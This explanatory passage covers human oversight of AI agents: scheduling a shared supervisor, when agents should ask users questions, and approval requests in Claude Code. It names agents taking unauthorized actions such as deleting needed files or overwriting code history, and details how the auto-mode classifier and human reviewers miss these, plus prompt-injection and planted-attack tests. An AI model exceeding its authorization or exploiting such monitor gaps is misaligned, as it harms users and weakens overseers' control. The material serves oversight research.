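### Why separate rankings can fail

A machine's priority index doesn't depend on the other machines. Wang and colleagues prove that no index with this property always picks the best question to answer next in their model. Their example has three tasks with no other work left, a manager who is always available, and records in which one search is enough to find an answer if it is there. A search loses 0.01 points, and a question with its answer loses 0.10. Task A loses 4 points per period of delay, and its answer is in the records with probability 0.75. Task B loses 1 point per period, and its answer is in the records with probability 0.10. Task C loses 0.5 points per period, and its answer is never in the records. The table gives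 the expected total loss for each choice of which task to answer first, assuming the best decisions afterwards.

| Tasks waiting | Answer A first | Answer B first | Answer C first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.100 | 6.135 | |
| A, B and C | 7.650 | 7.360 | 7.860 |

With only A and B, the manager should answer A first. When C joins them, the manager should answer B first, although nothing about A or B has changed, because C will then have a shorter expected wait. While the manager answers one of the first two, the agent on the other searches the records. If the manager starts with A, there is a 90% chance that B will still need an answer and go ahead of C, compared with a 25% chance for A if the manager starts with B. Answering B first therefore shortens C's expected wait by 0.65 periods, which gains 0.325 points and loses only 0.035 points on the other two tasks.

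Separate rankings can still be useful despite this result. In the example, answering A first with all three tasks waiting is only about 4% worse than the best choice, and Wang and colleagues find that approximate rankings can be useful. A poor choice does more harm when many tasks share a person who is seldom available, because it delays many other tasks.

### A price for shared attention

Wang and colleagues' own method, the pairwise coordination policy, calculates how much each pair of tasks delays each other. For tasks *i* and *j*, it finds the lowest expected cost of each task with a manager of its own, *Vᵢ* and *Vⱼ*, and the lowest cost when they share one, *Vᵢⱼ*. The price of sharing is the difference:

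Δᵢⱼ = *Vᵢⱼ* − *Vᵢ* − *Vⱼ*.

Suppose two tasks can only wait for the manager, who is available half the time, and one loses 4 points per period while the other loses 1. The manager should answer the 4-point task first, which makes the other wait two extra periods on average and so adds a loss of 2 points. To estimate the future loss for a larger set of tasks, the policy adds up the loss each task would have alone and the extra loss from sharing for every pair. In each period it chooses the combination of searches, work and questions with the lowest immediate loss plus estimated future loss, then recalculates once it sees what happened.

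Wang and colleagues tested the policy on 864 artificial sets of three or four tasks, for which they could compute the best possible policy. Its cost was 0.07% above the optimum on average and 1.87% above it in the worst case. Its average cost was 18% lower than with always asking about the most urgent task, 29% lower than with searching once before asking, and 31% lower than with asking in random order. They also proved that when no search can succeed, the policy's cost is at most twice the optimum.

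With three or four tasks, nearly all of the savings over the common rules come from weighing a search against a question sensibly. A simpler policy that does this without prices, with each agent planning as if it had the manager to itself, was only 1.24% above the optimum on the same tasks. The prices matter more as the number of tasks grows. In simulations with 48 tasks, the pairwise policy cost 12% less than the simpler one because it had agents search more, which left the manager free for the others.

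In a separate test, agents running on an OpenAI language model did the purchasing, reading documents and choosing suppliers, while a script played the manager. The pairwise policy had the lowest average cost in all four settings, tied with two other policies in one. When the manager was rarely available and searches were expensive, it saved 11% on average compared with the simpler policy. That is close to the 9.4% that the model predicted, but it is very uncertain because there were only ten sets of tasks per setting and the standard deviation was 27%.

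These results depend on the model's assumptions, and the artificial tasks came from the same model. The 0.07% figure shows that the pairwise calculation closely approximates the best policy in the model, not that the model describes real supervisors. The model assumes that every answer and every successful search is correct, that agents never act on a guess, and that the computer knows the probabilities in advance. When Wang and colleagues gave the computer wrong probabilities, the average cost rose to at most 0.74% above the optimum, but the worst case reached about 10%. The simpler policy did better when the computer underestimated how often the manager was available.

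The assumption about the manager's time is probably the least realistic. In the model, the manager's availability in one period is independent of availability in the next, and every answer is equally burdensome. Real supervisors tend to answer several questions in one sitting, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, so it would help to have the questions ready when they start. The model also leaves out approval fatigue and the time it takes to switch between tasks.

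### Remote assistance for driverless cars

Driverless taxis are a current example of a few people helping many machines. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per assistant. The assistants respond when a car sends a request rather than watching the cars continuously, and the car's software decides whether to follow their advice. Later in 2026, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*), so the fleet has grown by about half, and the February ratio may no longer hold.

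Seventy assistants on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, and Waymo's cars were giving more than 400,000 rides a week. Even if every assistant had been busy every minute, the average ride would have received less than 1.8 minutes of help, so the cars were making most driving decisions without help.

But 43 is not a fan-out, because some of the 3,000 cars are parked, charging or under repair at any moment, so each assistant covers fewer than 43 cars on the road. The assistants could also probably handle more cars than they do, since the company presumably keeps spare assistants so that requests don't wait long. Nobody outside the company can tell how busy the assistants are without knowing how often cars ask for help and how long each request takes. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, all seven companies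 it covered, including Waymo and Tesla, refused to disclose how often their assistants intervene.

Waymo does publish the delay on its connections, typically 150 milliseconds each way for assistants in the United States and 250 for those abroad. These figures cover only the signal's travel time, not the wait for a person to pick up the request, which in the queueing example was longer than the help itself. The senator also asked how long vehicles wait for a person. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, gave no figure but replied that its trucks have to remain safe if nobody responds, for example by pulling off the freeway. If this works, a long wait delays the truck but does not cause a crash, and the company can safely have fewer assistants than it would need if every request were urgent.

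Sharing requests among a group also lets each person cover more machines. In the queueing example, two supervisors with five machines each keep about 6.4 machines working in total. If both can help any of the ten, the number rises to 6.8 and the average wait falls from 3.7 to 2.6 minutes, because one can take a request while the other is busy. A group of 70 should gain much more. Sharing suits short requests that a stranger can understand from the car's cameras, such as whether a road is closed. It would suit coding agents less well, since the person who gave the agent its task often knows things that nobody else does.

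A supervisor's quick answer can also be wrong. The senator's report cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, after a remote assistant gave the car incorrect information. The software was supposed to reject dangerous advice but followed this advice.

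## When an AI agent should ask its user a question

A driverless car mostly needs help with the road, which a stranger can judge from the camera footage, whereas an AI agent often needs to know what its user wants, which only the user can tell it. Unlike a stuck car, the agent can also guess and carry on.

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz worked out when a program should guess and when it should ask. His test program, LookOut, read each email as the user opened it and could fill in a calendar appointment for a meeting the email mentioned. A classifier trained on about 1,000 messages estimated the probability that the user wanted this, and LookOut used the estimate to decide whether to go ahead, ask or do nothing.

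### Acting, asking or doing nothing

The best choice depends on that probability and on how good each outcome would be. Horvitz gives each outcome a utility between 0 and 1. The utilities in this table are invented.

| | User wants the action | User does not want it |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 1 |
| Ask | 0.85 | 0.75 |

Asking leads to the right result whether or not the user wants the action, but it takes the user some effort, and more of that effort is wasted if they don't want it. If *p* is the probability that the user wants the action, acting has an expected utility of *p*, doing nothing 1 − *p*, and asking 0.75 + 0.10*p*. The program should do nothing when *p* is below about 0.23, act when it is above about 0.83, and ask in between. If it cannot ask, it should act when *p* is above 0.5.

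If the user is busy and a question is worth 0.2 less whether or not they want the action, asking is best only when the probability that they want it is between about 0.41 and 0.61. If the question is worth 0.3 less, asking is never best. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action also does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else. If the utility of an unwanted action falls by 0.2 as well, the upper threshold goes back up to 0.68, so the program should act less often than it would if only the question were worth less.

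The seriousness of a mistake matters too. If the user is not busy but an unwanted action has a utility of −1, the program should ask if it is less than about 92% sure the user wants the action.

Designers can also make questions less disruptive. LookOut withdrew an ignored question after a wait that depended on how likely the user was to want the service. If such a design raised the utility of an unwanted question from 0.75 to 0.85, asking would be best when the probability that the user wants the service is between 0.15 and 0.85. LookOut could also do part of a job. For example, when it could not work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user.

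### What a question is worth

The table treats all questions alike, but some are more useful than others. Decision theorists measure the usefulness of a question by its value of information, which is how much better the agent's choice is likely to be once it has the answer. Dong and colleagues define it for a question *q* as

VoI(*q*) = Σ*ᵧ* p(*y* | *q*) · V(*bᵧ*) − V(*b*).

V(*b*) is the expected utility of the best action given the agent's present beliefs *b*. Each *y* is a possible answer, p(*y* | *q*) is its probability, and *bᵧ* is what the agent would believe after hearing it. The agent subtracts a penalty for asking from each question's value. If the highest result is positive, it asks that question, and otherwise it acts without asking. The alerting rule subtracts the same kind of penalty from the value of telling a person something sooner.

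Suppose an agent has to book either a direct flight or a cheaper one with a stop. It believes with probability 0.7 that the user prefers the direct one. The right flight is worth 10 points and the wrong one 4, so booking the direct flight now is worth 8.2 on average. If the agent asks which one the user prefers, it will get 10, so the question is worth 1.8. If interrupting the user subtracts 1 point, the agent should ask. If the wrong flight were worth 8 points, the question would be worth only 0.6, and the agent should book the direct flight without asking.

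The agent could instead ask whether the trip is for business. Suppose it considers both answers equally likely, and would put the probability that the user prefers the direct flight at 0.8 after a yes and 0.6 after a no. The agent would book the direct flight either way, so the question is worth nothing, even though the answer would tell it something about the user.

To do this calculation, an agent needs a list of things the user might want, the probability of each, the utility of each action in each case, the likely answers to each question, and the utility lost by asking. Dong and colleagues have the language model estimate most of these. The model gives a probability for each possible want, predicts how a user with that want would answer, and then re-estimates the probabilities given that answer. To keep the calculation manageable, they allow only questions with a few fixed answers. The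 method looks only one question ahead, so it can undervalue a question that is useful only together with the next one.

They tested the method in guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping. In 18 of 20 conditions it matched or beat every alternative, including those they had tuned separately for each task. They call the method parameter-free, but they supplied the penalty for asking a question and, in the guessing games, the value of a right answer, and anyone who deploys an agent has to find both.

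### Asking when the model is unsure

A simpler method is to have the agent ask whenever the language model's uncertainty passes a threshold. The model can state its confidence as a percentage, or a program can measure how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible answers. In the flight example, the agent is 70% sure in both versions, so with a confidence threshold it would ask in both or in neither, although the question is worth three times as much in one as in the other.

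The method also requires the model's confidence to be calibrated, so that when it is 80% confident, it is right about 80% of the time. Suppose a model is 90% confident that the user wants something but is right only 70% of the time in such cases. With the utilities in the first table, it would act, for an expected utility of 0.70, even though asking would give 0.82.

An agent needs more than good calibration to decide when to ask. A model that is 70% confident about every request and right about 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same whether or not a request needs a question.

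Most evidence on how well recent models judge when to ask is indirect. Chen and Chen (2026), in *JarvisBench*, cite three earlier benchmarks as showing that current agents are poorly calibrated about when to involve the user. They use "calibrated" loosely, because these benchmarks tested whether agents sought or anticipated what users wanted and did not compare stated probabilities with outcomes. A model might be well calibrated about facts and still misjudge what a particular person wants.

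### The cost of a question to the user

A designer who does not trust the model's estimates can simply limit the number of questions. *Ask Less, Ask Better*, by Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, tests such limits, which it calls interruption budgets. Counting questions would treat a useful question and a pointless one alike, so Zhang and colleagues also measure a user-attention cost:

cost = Σ*q* [1 + *e*(*q*) + *w*(*q*)].

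For each question *q*, a second language model scores *e*(*q*), how hard the question is to read and answer, and *w*(*q*), how avoidable it is, both from 0 to 1. The model rates a question as unavoidable only if the task needs the answer, the user can supply it, and the agent can neither find it in the conversation nor look it up. A clear, useful question might get a penalty of 1.4 units, and one that asks for something the user has already said might get about 2.

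To check this measure, two annotators compared pairs of conversations that contained the same number of questions. Excluding ties, they judged the conversation with the higher score more tiring 75% of the time, against 50% expected by chance. Most of this agreement came from how avoidable the questions were. Reading difficulty and question length each did little better than chance on their own. This suggests that people dislike avoidable questions more than long ones, though two people reading transcripts cannot show how tiring the questions are to answer.

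### Budgets of one to three questions

Zhang and colleagues ran eight language models on 382 customer-service tasks in four domains: retail, airline, phone support and online shopping. GPT-5.5 played the customer, starting with a general request and giving details only when asked. When the agents could ask as many questions as they wanted, they asked 2.84 per session on average and scored 49.4 out of 100 for completing the tasks, compared with 35.4 when they could ask none.

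| Budget | Attention cost saved | Reward kept | Gain from asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 question | 73% | 86% | 49% |
| 2 questions | 52% | 92% | 71% |
| 3 questions | 36% | 94% | 80% |

The reward column makes budgets look better than they are, because the agents would have earned most of that reward without asking anything. With a budget of one question, they lost half of the reward that questions added. A budget is better than letting the agent ask freely only for users who would give up more than about two points of reward to save one unit of attention.

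Part of the saving also comes from not counting exchanges that the company's rules require, such as identity checks. There were more than three of these per session, and if each counts as one unit, the savings fall to 38%, 27% and 17%. Agents also put more into each message when they could send fewer. With a budget of one, 64% of their messages contained several questions, compared with 53% with no limit.

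Telling the agents to ask sparingly, with no fixed limit, reduced the cost by only 16%. In online shopping, where agents already asked few questions, a limit of three raised the cost by 10%, probably because stating a limit led some models to ask more.

Some models gained much more from their questions than others. In phone support, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per session and gained 5.5 points from them, while the much newer GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. If a unit of attention is worth three points, the best budget was two or three questions for the three most efficient models and one for the other five. A more efficient model should therefore be allowed more questions, even though it may use fewer.

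### Checking questions against memory

Zhang and colleagues then gave the agents a way to screen their questions. Before an agent sent a question, the same model checked it against a record of everything the user had said, a summary of the task and the recent conversation. The model could approve, replace or block the question. With the same budgets, this cut the attention cost by a further 13% and lowered the reward by 0.8 points.

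The check removed 20% of the questions that the judge had rated least useful and only 5% of the most useful ones. The record of the user's words mattered because agents without it often asked again for a phone number they had already been given. When the agents had no lasting memory, the check removed good and bad questions alike, and the agents earned less for the same amount of attention. The improvement in the questions is less certain than the saving, because a judge from another company rated the improvement much smaller.

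Memory also caused a new kind of error in online shopping. When a product page listed several sizes, the check sometimes counted the list as the customer's choice of size and blocked the question. Zhang and colleagues then required a specific reason for each block, which raised the reward by 5.2 points with three models. The rule seemed to do harm in retail tasks during development, so they used it only for shopping.

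### Why the value-of-information gate failed

Zhang and colleagues also adapted Dong and colleagues' method to filter clarifying questions. The model listed up to five interpretations of what the user needed, gave each a probability, proposed up to four questions and predicted the replies. A question passed if it was expected to raise the probability of the likeliest interpretation by more than 0.27. In customer service, the filter saved no attention, and it raised the cost by 4.2% and lowered the reward by two points.

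One reason is that the gate was easy to pass. In a sample of reviews by three GPT models, the best question had a median estimated gain of 0.45 and was above the threshold in 82% of reviews. The gate rejected only 18% of drafts and replaced 37% with another question. Confirmations and suggestions skipped it, and in three of the four domains a message that failed repeatedly was still sent. The gate reduced the number of separate questions by about 15%, but it spread them over slightly more messages, and the penalty for interrupting applies to each message.

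A stricter gate was no better at choosing when to ask. With a threshold of 0.50 and no exceptions, three GPT models sent 1.73 messages per session and earned 51.0 points. With only a budget of two messages, they sent 1.63 and earned 54.5. When agents combined the original gate with a budget, they asked as often as with the budget alone but earned 4.5 fewer points.

The model's estimates of a question's value were probably the weak point. Among the questions that passed the gate, these estimates had no rank correlation (0.00) with the judge's ratings. Looking only at questions that passed would weaken any correlation, but the two scores also measured different things. The gate's score reflected how much uncertainty an answer would remove, while the judge's rating also reflected whether the agent could find the answer itself. Asking for an order number, for example, can remove a lot of uncertainty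 but is pointless if the number is in the company's database. The pairwise coordination policy avoids this problem by weighing searching against asking.

The result is therefore poor evidence against the value of information itself, because this gate ignored how much a wrong action would matter. Taking that into account is the method's main advantage over a confidence threshold. The possibilities in Dong and colleagues' guessing games were also a known list of 100 animals or 15 diseases, whereas a customer-service agent has to make up its own list. If what the user wants is not on that list, the probabilities will be wrong however carefully the model estimates them.

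### Noticing that the user is needed

All these methods start when an agent is already considering a question. But an agent may also keep working without noticing that it has reached a decision that belongs to the user. Chen and Chen built their benchmark, JarvisBench, around such decisions. A separate program called Jarvis watches the agents and can pause one between actions, ask the user a question and pass on the answer. The benchmark has 20 tasks for single agents and 10 projects that two or three agents share. The initial instructions are enough for the agents to start, and the decision comes up only during the work.

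With GPT-5.6 Sol as the watching program, every completed combination improved, by 4.9 to 24.7 points out of 100 on single-agent tasks and by 12.5 to 28.2 on shared projects. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scored 59.0 on the single-agent tasks without the program and 83.1 with it. With Opus, the program sent an average of 0.70 requests per task, so it sent none on at least 30% of tasks, although every task contained a decision for the user. When GPT-5.6 Sol was also the working agent, the program averaged 0.55 requests per task, so it sent none on at least 45%, and the score rose by only 4.9 points.

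More requests did not always bring a larger gain. GPT-OSS-120B sent 0.85 requests per task when it watched Claude Opus 4.8, more than GPT-5.6 Sol did, but the score rose only half as much. As in the customer-service tests, some models are better at finding the question that matters.

Chen and Chen compared the program with an agent that could not reach the user, so their results do not show that a separate program is better than an agent that asks for itself. They also included only tasks in which one answer from the user could make a clear difference, so the base rate of real need was 100% and the benchmark barely measures needless questions. In ordinary work, where most steps need nothing from the user, a program this quick to ask might ask many needless questions.

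### What simulated users leave out

In JarvisBench, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a language model played the user. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, checked how realistic such users are. They had 451 people play the customers in 165 retail and airline tasks, and compared them with 31 simulated users facing the same agent. On a 0-to-100 scale of resemblance to people, the best simulator scored 76.0, while groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. The simulators were more cooperative than the people and gave more information at the start. They seldom objected to the agent's mistakes and rated the agent too highly. Agents also succeeded more often with them. The people were paid to follow a script, so real customers might differ even more from the simulators.

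*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on retail tasks. The simulations overestimated agents' success on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones. The success rate also varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the user, which is as large as the entire loss of reward from a budget of one question. This variation is less of a problem for Zhang and colleagues' comparisons, because they used the same simulated user throughout.

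The value of asking depends heavily on how much users volunteer. Zhang and colleagues repeated part of their study with the original instructions for the simulated customers, who then revealed more unprompted. With no budget, GPT-6 Astra's attention cost fell by almost half. Budgets still saved attention, but the memory check was less reliable. With a budget of one question, the check raised GPT-6 Astra's reward by 11.7 points with the reticent customers but lowered it by 2.5 points with the more open ones. Nobody knows which kind is closer to real customers, who probably vary.

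Simulated users also answer immediately, never tire of questions and have no other work. The user-attention cost is the same whether the user is idle or concentrating, although in the email example the cost of an alert was 16 times higher when the user was concentrating. An agent with a budget therefore still needs an estimate of interruptibility to decide when to ask.

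## Approval requests for the actions of AI agents

An agent that understands what its user wants can still choose a harmful way to do it. If a user asks it to tidy up a project, it might delete files that somebody needs without being unsure enough to ask first. Many agents therefore need permission before they act. An approval request holds a single action until a person allows or refuses it. A person can get dozens or hundreds of these requests a day, and people approve nearly all of them.

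### How an approval request works

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, acts through tool calls, such as searching a file, changing it or running a command. In manual mode, the agent can read and search freely, but the program pauses it before each file change or command. The user sees the proposed action and can allow it, refuse it, or allow it and tell the program not to ask again about actions of that kind.

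Other modes require fewer approvals, and one skips the checks entirely. In auto mode, a language model acting as a classifier reviews the riskier actions in the user's place. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions now start in auto mode on every plan unless someone has set a different default.

An approval request is useful only if the person can tell from it what will happen. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents that work on files, and found that the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the users had approved everything automatically, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to their files, and a command that runs a script can do whatever the script contains.

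A design called *Shall We Approve?* (2026) carries out a command provisionally and reports its effects to an automated approver, which then allows or blocks the command. The same report would probably help a human reviewer at least as much.

### High approval rates

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of requests. By August, the figure in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* was 97%. Anthropic sees such a high rate as a sign of approval fatigue.

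The approval rate alone doesn't prove inattention. If one action in a thousand is dangerous, a reviewer who refuses every dangerous action and nothing else approves 99.9% of requests. Users who refuse 3% of requests refuse 30 in a thousand, so at that base rate nearly all their refusals are about something other than danger. The rise from 93% to 97% could also mean that the agents got better. To detect inattention, researchers need to know how often people refuse the requests they should refuse.

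Anthropic also found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented before starting work. This is better evidence than the approval rate, because it shows that users of the same product often refuse other kinds of request. But a plan is a proposal about the user's own project, and a user may want changes to a plan that is safe. The gap between 39% and 3% may therefore be partly due to the difference between the two kinds of request, and not only to attention.

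Users' settings are more direct evidence that the requests bother them. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a request, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks turned off.

The survey *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help. Developers who had heard of incidents with agents had 2.76 times the odds of approving without close review (95% confidence interval 1.32 to 5.78), after the researchers adjusted for how much and how long they had used agents. Developers who worked on systems where a failure could do physical, medical or operational harm reported less careful approval than others for six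 of seven types of action. Some developers may have relied on the later code review as their main check. That is sensible for an edit, which they can undo, but not for a command that deletes a database.

### A test with planted commands

To measure how often people refuse dangerous requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which could not run even if the tester approved it.

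Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous commands, while the classifier behind auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests. The classifier's block rate did not change with session length.

The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused only 6 that the classifier allowed. Testers caught about 15% of the commands the classifier blocked but only 5% of the 116 it let through, so the commands it missed seem to have been harder for people too. Having a person check every command the classifier allowed would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

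This is a vendor's study of its own product. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose and knew little about what the commands might damage. A developer whose own database is at risk would probably check requests more carefully, but a real developer may also go months without seeing a dangerous one, which makes it easier to stop checking. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, which a designer would need to know to compare the two kinds of review fully.

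Each tester saw only one planted command, so the study did not measure how any one person's attention changed. The 17% and 5% figures come from different people. The fall resembles the vigilance decrement, but it may have occurred partly because the testers who got through 50 requests were the fastest clickers from the start.

Even if real developers refused dangerous commands three times as often as the testers did, they would still refuse only about 41% of them, less than half the classifier's share. Fatigue cannot explain most of the misses, because testers approved 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

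### Reviewers who expect a threat

People catch many more threats when they know what to look for. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* analyzes about 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 plays of a browser game in which the player allows or blocks a coding agent's commands under time pressure. The average player caught two thirds of the threats, nearly five times the share that Anthropic's testers caught.

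The most likely reason is that about 34% of the commands in the game were threats, and the players knew that finding them was the goal. The people who chose to play may also have cared more about security than most. Players missed 12% of obviously destructive commands but 35% of commands that opened files outside the task, such as files of stored passwords.

The players' caution caused many false alarms. They blocked a routine command that clears out old build files 45% of the time. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the harmless commands. Another 7% approved everything. At work, where threats are rare, a developer who blocked harmless commands this often would get little use out of an agent.

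Players also missed more threats toward the end of a game. Fatigue is an unlikely cause because each game had only ten commands, and the author suggests that players may have rushed as time ran out.

Some commands had no right answer. Players split almost evenly on one that displayed a personal settings file, because some developers keep passwords there and others don't. Only the computer's owner can know whether the file contains passwords, which is a reason to ask the owner. But an approval request is not much use if it doesn't mention that the file may contain passwords.

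### The classifier's two stages

Claude Code's auto mode allows reading, searching and anything that the user's narrower rules permit without sending these actions to the classifier. It also allows changes to files inside the project, since the user can review them later in the version history. All other actions, including shell commands and changes elsewhere on the computer, go to the classifier.

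The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Anthropic removes the explanations so that an agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier performed worse when it also received the explanations and tool results.

The first stage is a fast filter that gives a yes or no and leans toward blocking. If it flags an action, a second stage reviews the same information with step-by-step reasoning and can release the action. The rates in the first two rows of the table are Anthropic's. The other rows apply them to 100,000 actions, of which 100 are dangerous.

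| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (false alarms) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions allowed (misses) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Dangerous actions blocked | 93 | 83 |
| Harmless actions blocked | 8,490 | 400 |
| Predictive value of a block | 1.1% | 17% |

Even with both stages, about five of every six blocks would be false alarms. The second stage prevents about 8,090 false alarms but allows about ten additional dangerous actions. By the formula for an alarm's threshold, the second stage is worth having only if a miss is less than about 780 times as bad as a false alarm.

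A ratio that high is plausible because a false alarm here does little harm. The agent receives the reason for the block and usually finds another way, so nobody has to look at it. Losing a production database could easily be more than 780 times as bad as one wasted attempt. But repeated false alarms do reach a person, because Claude Code goes back to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. An agent would reach 20 false alarms after about 235 harmless actions at the first stage's rate, and after about 5,000 at the combined rate.

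The predictive value of 17% is only a rough guide, because the false-alarm and miss rates behind it come from different samples. Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 actions from its own employees' ordinary work, and misses on 52 real cases in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. Dangerous actions that nobody noticed are missing from the second sample, and they may also be harder for the classifier to detect. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for actions of this kind could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The base rate of 1 in 1,000 is an assumption, and it matters even more. The predictive value would be 68% if one action in 100 were dangerous, and 2% if one in 10,000 were.

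In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" wants the agent to tidy a proposed change, but has not given it permission to overwrite the code's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change worth its side effects. Asking the user would settle such cases, because the user knows what they meant.

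### Independent and commissioned tests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on this weakness with 128 requests for four kinds of maintenance work, such as deleting old branches of a program or restarting services. Each request made the user's aim clear but left some doubt about which targets it covered or how much harm a mistake could do. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode allowed 81% of those that went beyond what the user had authorized (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

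More than a third of the 253 actions were changes to files inside the project, which never reach the classifier. Among the 160 that reached it, the classifier still missed 70.3% of the unauthorized actions and blocked 31.9% of the authorized ones. According to the counts in Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, 142 of the 253 actions (56%) were unauthorized. Another Anthropic model judged which actions were unauthorized, and people checked its judgments.

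Ji and colleagues say that their result does not contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose ambiguous cases. Their result shows that a classifier's miss rate is hard to interpret without knowing the mix of cases. The testers' study used commands that were clearly dangerous, no matter who had asked for them. For vague requests, the classifier could have a much smaller advantage, or none, over a person who knows what they meant, and neither study tested such a person.

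Anthropic has since made changes. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set that had succeeded. After the changes, the miss rate on all of Apollo's attacks, including some that Anthropic never saw, fell from 12% to 7%. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

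Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent will read. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This is limited evidence for the classifier, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the newest models with the permission checks turned off, so most of the resistance apparently came from the models themselves. The 720 attempts were also ten repetitions of each of 72 scenarios, which provide much less evidence than 720 different scenarios would.

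In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that the classifier is better than asking people to approve everything, but points out that 11% of the planted commands still got through and wants more independent confirmation. He prefers to run agents where they have no access to data or tools that could do serious harm, which reduces the damage if either the classifier or a person misses a harmful command.

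Anthropic's evidence from real use is harder to interpret. Among sessions that its safety system flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These figures exclude unflagged sessions, and a model did the grading. Users also choose their own mode, so the people and tasks may have differed.

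### When more requests make a system less safe

If approval fatigue is real, a system that asks for approval of every action could be less safe than one that asks about only some. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated this with 125 proposed agent actions, many deliberately hard to judge. He labeled 42 safe and the other 83 dangerous enough to need approval or to be blocked outright. An automated guard gives each action a risk score, allows those below a threshold and escalates the rest to a person.

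If the person never made mistakes, the best policy would be to escalate almost everything. Turan counts a needless request as 1 point, and allowing one of the worst actions as 50, and the guard was too weak to separate the two reliably. He then assumes that the person's probability of catching a dangerous action is

*r* = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, *ℓ* − *C*)),

where *ℓ* is the number of requests so far and *C* is the person's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the person catches everything up to the 25th request, half of the dangerous actions by the 50th, and a fifth from the 65th onward. If the guard escalates all 125 actions, about half of them reach a person who is down to that last level.

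| Capacity | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions allowed at that share | Dangerous actions allowed if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating too few actions leaves dangerous ones to a weak guard, and escalating too many uses up the person's attention on harmless ones, so the safest share is somewhere in between. Turan acknowledges that this result follows directly from the assumption that people tire. The simulation therefore shows how large the effect could be under that assumption, but not that it exists.

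Turan also acknowledges that it is optimistic to assume a fresh reviewer is perfect. His reviewer catches 100% at first and 20% when most exhausted, which is still more than the 17% that Anthropic's testers caught early in a session.

With such a reviewer, changing the share of actions escalated would achieve little, since at least 83% of the escalated dangers would get through at any setting. The designer first has to improve how well the reviewer catches dangers before fatigue sets in. But the testers saw requests that no guard had filtered, and almost all of them were harmless. If a guard escalated only suspicious actions, more of the requests would involve real problems, and the reviewer would have a reason to read them, as the players in the browser game did. This is a better argument for asking less often than fatigue alone, because it also applies to the first request of the day.

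In the simulation, Turan also had a language model label the actions from the viewpoints of a cautious, a pragmatic and a strictly rule-following reviewer. The three agreed only moderately (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance). The pragmatic reviewer considered 87 actions safe, while the cautious one considered only 45 safe. Real reviewers might agree more or less than these, but if they differ as much, no single threshold for the guard will suit everyone.

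### Redesigning the work around the reviewer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that designers should treat the reviewer's needs as seriously as the agent's abilities. Like Bainbridge, they expect automation to wear down the skills people need to oversee it. Approvals can also become training data. If tired people approve whatever has a confident, easily skimmed summary, training on their approvals could produce agents that write more such summaries, which would make review even harder. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a risk and have not measured it.

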